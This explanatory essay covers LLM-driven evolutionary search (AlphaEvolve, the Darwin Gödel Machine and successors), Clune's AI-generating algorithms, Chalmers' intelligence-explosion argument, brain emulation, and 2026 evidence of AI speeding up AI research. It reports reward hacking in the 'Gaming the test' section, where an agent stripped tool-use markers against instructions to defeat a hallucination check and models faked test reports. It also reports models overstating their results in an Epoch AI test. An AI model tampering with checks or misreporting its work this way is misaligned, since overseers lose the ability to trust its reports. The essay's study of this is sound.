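*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, an early system of this kind. Google DeepMind (2023) announced it as the first use of language models to make discoveries on open mathematical problems. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small model, and using a larger model didn't help.

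Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs only thousands of suggestions, and does better with better models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
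2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model writes edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It stores the program and its score in the database.

The 2025 version used a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. Candidates faced easy tests first, so the system spent little computing on bad ones and could spend about 100 hours of it on a promising one. The database combined two older ideas from evolutionary computing by keeping the best candidate of each of many kinds and letting separate populations evolve side by side.

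To find out whether the evolution mattered, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its own earlier successes. Results got clearly worse on both tasks they tried, and they also got worse when the team removed the background information from the prompts. On one of the tasks, the team also tested using only a small model, allowing changes to only one part of the program, and stopping the system from evolving its own prompts. Each of these changes made the results worse. The system's performance therefore depends heavily on the language model, but also on the evolution and the prompts.

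### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, so using his method twice takes

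7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, they could not be used on larger matrices by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. Applied five times over, AlphaEvolve's method multiplies 1,024 by 1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But it uses complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so it saves nothing on matrices of real numbers. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known method for 13 other matrix sizes.

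It evolved a program that searches for these methods, rather than the methods themselves, starting from a standard program that uses gradient descent. The improvements took 15 mutations, which added random noise, changed the starting values and penalised numbers not close to whole or half numbers. Many of these techniques are familiar in machine learning, but nobody had found this combination.

Novikov and colleagues also tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics, many of them suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved it on about 20%. Some of the improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, when the record was 592. On a problem set by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper limit from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve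 của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports that it later raised the lower limits of five Ramsey numbers, each by one. (A Ramsey number is how many people a party needs to guarantee a certain number of mutual acquaintances or of mutual strangers.)

At Google, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. If a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

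−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job takes half of each scores −3. One on which it takes half the processing capacity and a tenth of the memory scores −5.8. The rule thus avoids leaving machines with plenty of memory but no processing capacity, or the reverse. Google tested it in a simulator, then used it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they can read it.

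AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Training involves multiplying huge matrices, which software first divides into tiles. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size, which made this operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding the rule took days instead of months. This is a case of an AI system helping to make its successor, but it sped up training without changing what the model learns.

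Other developers can get similar results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for other people to use, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

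The system starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model never changes, so only the tools, prompts and procedures around it evolve.

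The chance of an agent being picked is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the fraction of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets about 0.05. Poor agents therefore still have a chance to become ancestors.

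The tests came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and requests from open-source software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it was given, while the original solved 20%. The table also includes results for versions with a part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
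| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the progress, because one bad change then handicapped every later agent. The best agent's ancestry included two steps that lowered the score, much like the harmful mutations on the way to EQU in Avida. Self-modification mattered less, since the system still achieved almost two-thirds of the gain on SWE-bench when the original agent made all the changes. The full version also had the advantage of a larger budget. Its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

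Many of the changes were sensible but ordinary. For example, the agent learned to replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to try a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt. The final agent was about as good as the best verified open-source agent designed by people for SWE-bench at the time, but worse than the best commercial ones.

Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks and models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot set, which it had never seen, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same model. But the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only just over one percentage point on that benchmark with either of two other models. It also scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot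 set, well below its 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it. Part of the gain was evidently specific to those tasks and to the model used during the search.

### Gaming the test

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that would stop inventing tool results. The language model sometimes wrote a fake command and a fake report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To catch this, the researchers added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool, then checked whether the model had copied those markers into its own text.

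One agent got a perfect score of 2 after two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect a fake. Another agent scored 1.67 by honestly reducing the problem. The checking code was hidden from the agents, and this kind of cheating happened more often when agents could see the code.

The researchers found no such cheating when they inspected the agents from the main coding experiments. But digital organisms had found similar loopholes through random mutations, and an agent that can read and edit code has more ways to look for them. Hiding the test doesn't help if the agent can infer how it works, as this one apparently did.

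### Successors in 2026

Later systems mostly changed the method for choosing parents and edits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of by its own score. This makes sense if the aim is to find good ancestors, since an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept this method of selection and gave the editing agent more evidence. Earlier systems usually showed it one failed attempt. This system can also show it two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents from different lineages at the same task. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on five parts of an agent's code but share only two of them. If one fault caused both failures, the editing agent needs to check only those two parts instead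 of five.

This raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% with a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same evolved code reached 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system scored 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and gives 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. These figures don't show which search method is better, because the systems used different language models. The Mendel system's starting agent already did better on Polyglot than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final one.

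The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed procedure for deciding what to improve. It relies on coding skill helping with both the tests and self-modification, which would not be the case if the task were, for example, writing poetry. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore let the agent rewrite the improvement procedure as well. The agent added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. An improvement procedure that evolved on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, also helped produce better agents for grading mathematical proofs. But the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. The researchers say they have not shown that improvement accelerates.

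### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In 2019, Jeff Clune, who later helped lead the Darwin Gödel Machine project, proposed a much more ambitious way to build general AI. An AI-generating algorithm would start from scratch and discover what it needs. *AI-GAs* contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent dozens or hundreds of components and then somehow combine them.

Clune argues, like Sutton in his "bitter lesson", that learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones. For example, researchers once wrote programs to detect edges and textures in images, but after 2012 neural networks that learned their own features did better. He adds that this is the only approach known to work, since evolution produced the human mind, though the observation selection effect weakens that evidence. He hopes researchers can make this approach work with far less computation than evolution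 used.

The proposal has three parts, and none of them is finished:

- **Evolving architectures.** By 2019, automatic search had already designed networks that beat hand-designed ones at image recognition. Such searches choose among components that people invented, and people also designed the transformer.
- **Evolving learning rules.** AlphaEvolve improved an existing gradient-based search program, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) tries to evolve a learnable optimiser from nothing. These methods produce parts of a learning system rather than a general way of learning.
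- **Generating environments.** Clune thought this was the hardest part, and his own example was POET with its obstacle courses. Language models can now suggest new tasks and help create simulated worlds, but no one has shown that such worlds can keep producing harder problems that lead to general intelligence.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does none of the three. Its neural network is frozen, the company that trained the network chose the learning rule, and people chose the tasks. In 2019, Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm was somewhat more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first, though he was very unsure. Progress since then has come mainly from training human-designed networks on enormous amounts of data. These networks needed far fewer separate components than he feared, which weakens his case against the manual approach.

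### Dependence on a score and on a trained model

All of these systems need a test that a computer can run many times. They therefore suit mathematics and software, where answers that are hard to find are often easy to check. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that require manual experiments. Even when a computer can run the test, writing it can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

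Nobody has a comparable score for general intelligence. A language model could grade candidates, as AlphaEvolve already allows for qualities such as simplicity, but the candidates might evolve to exploit the grader's mistakes. Researchers are looking for ways around this problem. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes removing evaluation, and it cites a "Red Queen Gödel Machine" that evolves the evaluators along with the agents. If the evaluators also evolve, something must still ensure that they reward real ability.

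The other dependence is on the language model, which learned to program from human work. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits what their agent can achieve. They add that newer models need less elaborate code around them to do well on current coding tests, so some of what evolution discovers may soon be unnecessary. Evolution can still make new discoveries with such a model, since no one had written down the 48-step multiplication method before. But the search started with a great deal of human knowledge about how to look for such a method.

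### Whether this repeats evolution

Unlike evolution strategies, these systems have lineages, and a weak candidate can become the ancestor of a strong one. They differ from natural evolution mainly in how mutations arise. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, language models look for the cause of a failure and propose a fix, as Turing expected an experimenter to do.

This explains much of the saving. The Avida populations that evolved EQU each produced tens of millions of programs, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands to improve far more complicated programs. But the count for AlphaEvolve excludes the computing used to train its language model and the evolution of the people whose code the model learned from.

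AlphaEvolve and similar systems therefore provide good evidence that engineers can use selection to improve capable systems, but almost none about whether blind variation and selection could produce intelligence with a feasible amount of computation. None of these projects attempts to test that, which would require also evolving the model that writes the mutations, without any human writing for it to learn from.

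## From human-level to far beyond it

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that progress would not stop at machines as intelligent as people. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that is better than people at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers turned this into an argument:

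1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence.

"Soon" means within decades. He suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His emulation and evolution arguments support only the claim about human-level AI. The step to AI more intelligent than any human relies on extendible methods, and the step to superintelligence relies on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionally better at designing intelligent systems.

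Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across such different systems. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and some link between that ability and others that people care about. If better programs write still better programs, and good programming goes along with good scientific reasoning, both abilities should improve rapidly.

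### Which methods can be extended

Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it isn't extendible, meaning that we can't easily improve the method to produce greater intelligence. He says the same of brain emulation on its own, but thinks artificial evolution probably is extendible.

The experiments with digital organisms make that last claim less obvious. Artificial worlds tend to stop producing anything new, and running them for longer rarely helps. A search that had reached human-level intelligence would have avoided this problem until then, but it could still get stuck at that level. Its tests would also have to distinguish superhuman candidates from human-level ones. That is feasible in mathematics and programming, where people can check answers they could not have found, and competition between candidates could supply ever harder opponents.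 Superhuman ability is much harder to recognize in skills such as political judgment. So artificial evolution could probably take some abilities beyond human level, but not others.

Chalmers argues that emulated people could speed up the search for an extendible method, either by doing AI research themselves or by letting others study and modify a working brain. His argument therefore doesn't require emulation itself to be extendible.

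### What emulated people could gain

Suppose a laboratory scans one good AI researcher and runs 1,000 copies at 100 times normal speed. In a calendar year, each copy lives through a century, and together they do

1,000 copies × 100 years = 100,000 years of work.

The cost depends on how much detail an emulation needs. If each copy needs 10¹⁹ FLOPS to run at normal speed, the team would need 10²⁴ FLOPS, which would take ten billion of the $10,000 graphics processors that Carlsmith priced in 2020. If each copy needs only 10¹⁵ FLOPS, a million of those processors would be enough, at a cost of $10 billion.

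The research would not go 100,000 times faster, though. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of experiments that nobody can hurry. At 100 times normal speed, the thinking takes less than three days, but the whole project still takes about three months, only about four times as fast as before. The other 999 copies help if they can divide the work or each try a different idea, but they all start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

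Communication delays also limit how fast an emulation can run. A spike takes about a millisecond to affect the next neuron, so a computer running a brain at 1,000 times normal speed has about a microsecond to deliver it. Fast data-centre networks take about that long to pass on a single message, which leaves no time for calculation. Much higher speeds would probably need purpose-built hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of emulated workers in *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers could copy a few hundred of the most productive people as often as they liked, so competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an emulation. Because the workforce could grow as fast as factories could make computers, Hanson expected the economy to double about every month. He assumed that a typical emulation would think in much the same way as a person but about a thousand times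 faster, so the growth in his forecast comes from more and faster thinking rather than better thinking.

Copies might also cooperate better than ordinary colleagues. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy who cares mainly about a shared goal might agree to be deleted after finishing a task, knowing that others will carry on. The group could also save the state of a member whose loyalty it had tested, then start new copies from that state, which later experience would not have altered. This would reduce the need to check up on members, which is a large part of running any organisation. Shulman thought such groups could help solve global coordination problems but could also override the values of everyone else.

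Chalmers doesn't count any of these gains as an increase in intelligence. A dog that thought a thousand times faster still couldn't learn algebra. But he admits that the difference between speed and intelligence can become hard to see. In his reply to critics, he imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if its methods were no better than ours, he thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. This would be hard to achieve with emulations, though. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so each emulated genius would have to run about 160 million times faster than a human brain.

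The most direct way to make an emulation more intelligent is to edit it. Researchers could make a thousand copies, change something different in each, such as how readily certain synapses strengthen, and keep the changes that improved reasoning. They would in effect be running an evolutionary algorithm on people, which would make emulation extendible. But each copy with a failed edit would also be a person, or at least something that behaves like one. Small changes to brain chemistry can already disturb memory, mood and personality, and a test lasting a few minutes would miss damage that takes months to appear.

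### Do better designers keep making better designers?

Chalmers considers the possibility that intelligence brings diminishing returns. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this pattern with two others. Its target is 100 times human intelligence, a multiple Chalmers suggests as an example.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Generations to reach 100 times |
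|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 times | 49 |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%…) | 1.33 times | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Half the previous gain (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%…) | 1.21 times | Never |

In the middle row, intelligence has no upper limit, but superintelligence would still take so many generations that it would be practically impossible. A case for superintelligence therefore has to show that the gains stay large, not just that minds can always get better.

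The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires a minimum gain in every generation, so McDermott would have to show that such gains won't continue. That reply is logically correct, but Chalmers still has to show that the gains will continue. His main evidence is that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He suggests that Alan Turing's ability to design things was not so far above an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

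Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this evidence is far too thin. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that large gains will continue for dozens of generations. Thorstad also objects to treating intelligence and skill at design as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right.

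Chalmers reports a parody that raises the same doubt. A teacher in one of his audiences pointed out that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who would train better ones still, until there was a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this, partly because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and partly because pupils' brains limit what they can learn. Software isn't limited by pupils' brains, but a program that is 10% better at designing AI may well not produce successors that are 10% better at it.

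Thorstad argues more generally that fast growth rarely lasts. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because companies spent vastly more on that research.

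He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Eliminating nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time makes it only ten times faster. Energy, materials and the size of atoms set further limits. Performance also tends to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

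The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that rescaling the measure of intelligence can turn an explosion into steady growth, or the reverse. There may be no good answer to whether the gains are "really" proportional, and it is more useful to ask what the systems can do.

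The point about ideas getting harder to find is stronger, but it overlooks that better AI also adds researchers. Suppose that whenever AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes only three-quarters as long, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If each doubling takes three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. Thorstad acknowledges that some models that support an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity. His argument therefore can't rule one out without an estimate of how fast productivity falls in AI research. However, the example assumes that extra researchers are useful without extra computers for their experiments, and a shortage of computers is the kind of bottleneck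 he has in mind.

Chalmers also replies that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He adds that more intelligent designers might find a quite different design and jump to it, rather than being limited to small improvements on the last one. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest intelligence possible. This last point is persuasive, but it shows only that intelligence can exceed ours, and gives little indication of how fast anyone could get there.

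The computer scientist Peter Bentley, who works on evolutionary algorithms, raised a more practical doubt in a 2018 collection for the European Parliament. He called it a myth that an AI able to modify itself would make itself superintelligent. In his view, intelligence improves only under pressure from suitable challenges, different kinds of intelligence need different structures, and more capable systems take longer to test. An AI that rewrites its own code without hard problems to solve would have no way to test which changes are improvements.

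The record of artificial evolution supports much of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at programming by changing its own code, but it relied on tests that people had chosen, and one of its agents learned to cheat on a test. Still, Bentley's argument is a better reason to expect self-improvement to be uneven than to think it can't go far, because AI systems already have many challenges in mathematics and software and can help write the tests.

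### What AI already contributes to AI research

Thorstad and Chalmers wrote before anyone could measure AI's effect on its own development at a leading company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data and access to staff for about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

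According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though this estimate is also very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

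The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People may count extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

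Even if the staff were right, the two figures could both be true. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument with numbers that fit Anthropic, though nobody has published the real shares. The overall speedup could be much larger if AI also took over some of the remaining 45%.

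This is a modest form of the feedback that Good predicted, in which AI helps to build better AI and progress speeds up as a result. It's also evidence against the idea that falling research productivity must already be slowing AI down. But one year at one company is too little to establish the proportionality thesis, which holds that each improvement in the models brings at least as large an improvement in the ability to build the next ones. METR adds that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months but was not confident about this.

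Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

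*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of a more demanding ability, inventing a new method without human help. The team chose a training technique that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. In this technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had to find their own technique that improved performance by as much. They could run experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, but the best result achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

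This was one invention, and a human researcher given the same assignment might also have failed. Still, the result fits what Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response to METR, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarised METR as finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further by default. AI can apparently double the speed of research while people still supply many of the key ideas. If it begins to supply those too, people will no longer limit the pace, and evidence from 2026 will be a poor guide to what happens next.

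### Which would come first

If superintelligence is ever built, machine learning will probably produce it well before anyone emulates a human brain. Even Schons's optimistic forecast puts a human emulation in the late 2040s. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, but OpenAI could miss this one by two decades and still finish before Schons's date. Evolving intelligence from scratch looks even further away because it would need so much computing.

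Very capable AI would bring brain emulation closer, since it could trace neurons, design experiments and write better models. But much of the work is physical. People or robots would still have to preserve, slice and image a brain, and measure how living neurons change over hours and days. Nerve cells grown for such experiments can take months to mature. A careful team would also test the whole procedure on mice before destroying a human brain. Even with superintelligent help, the physical work would probably take a year or more, and AI could advance a long way meanwhile.

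The first emulations would be expensive too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, which is 12,500 to 37,500 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, one emulated person would cost $25,000 to $75,000 an hour to run, or more if the calculations needed extra processors. Few employers would pay that for work that an AI or a living person could do. Better software could make emulations much cheaper, but it could do the same for AI.

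A long international halt to AI development could reverse the order. It would have to last for decades at the current pace of brain research, or for less time if governments moved a large share of AI spending into emulation. Governments would also have to stop anyone from using the new knowledge of brains to build AI.

Some people hope for that order because they think emulations would be safer. Chalmers argues that an emulated human would probably keep the original's basic values, so a world of emulations would be more familiar than a world of machines designed from scratch. A group of trusted researchers, copied and sped up, could work out how to make other AI safe before anyone built it. Later they might improve their own minds step by step and become a superintelligence that still cared about people.

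Human values don't guarantee good behaviour, especially in a person who has suddenly gained a thousand copies and enormous power. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal for an hour and then become confused, or turn into a different person over several months. The more its makers edited it to increase its intelligence, the less reason there would be to trust it because of its human origin. Each volunteer would also have to die before being scanned.

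The opposite worry is that research on emulation would make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will understand parts of the brain, perhaps including how it learns so much from so little data. AI developers could use such discoveries immediately, without waiting to understand the parts that give people their concern for others. Filling gaps in a brain model with machine learning adds to the problem, because training can make the model work better without making it more like the person. For example, the fly-vision models detected motion well but got particular neurons wrong.

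How serious this is depends on what the research finds. A wiring map alone reveals little about learning rules. Byrnes favours work on the brain's inborn drives because it might help safety more than it helps AI's abilities. Neuroscience has also contributed few of the recent advances in AI. AI is now speeding up its own development, so a discovery about the brain would have to be important and come early to change the pace much. The hope of safer emulations depends on an even larger success, which would also have to come in time.
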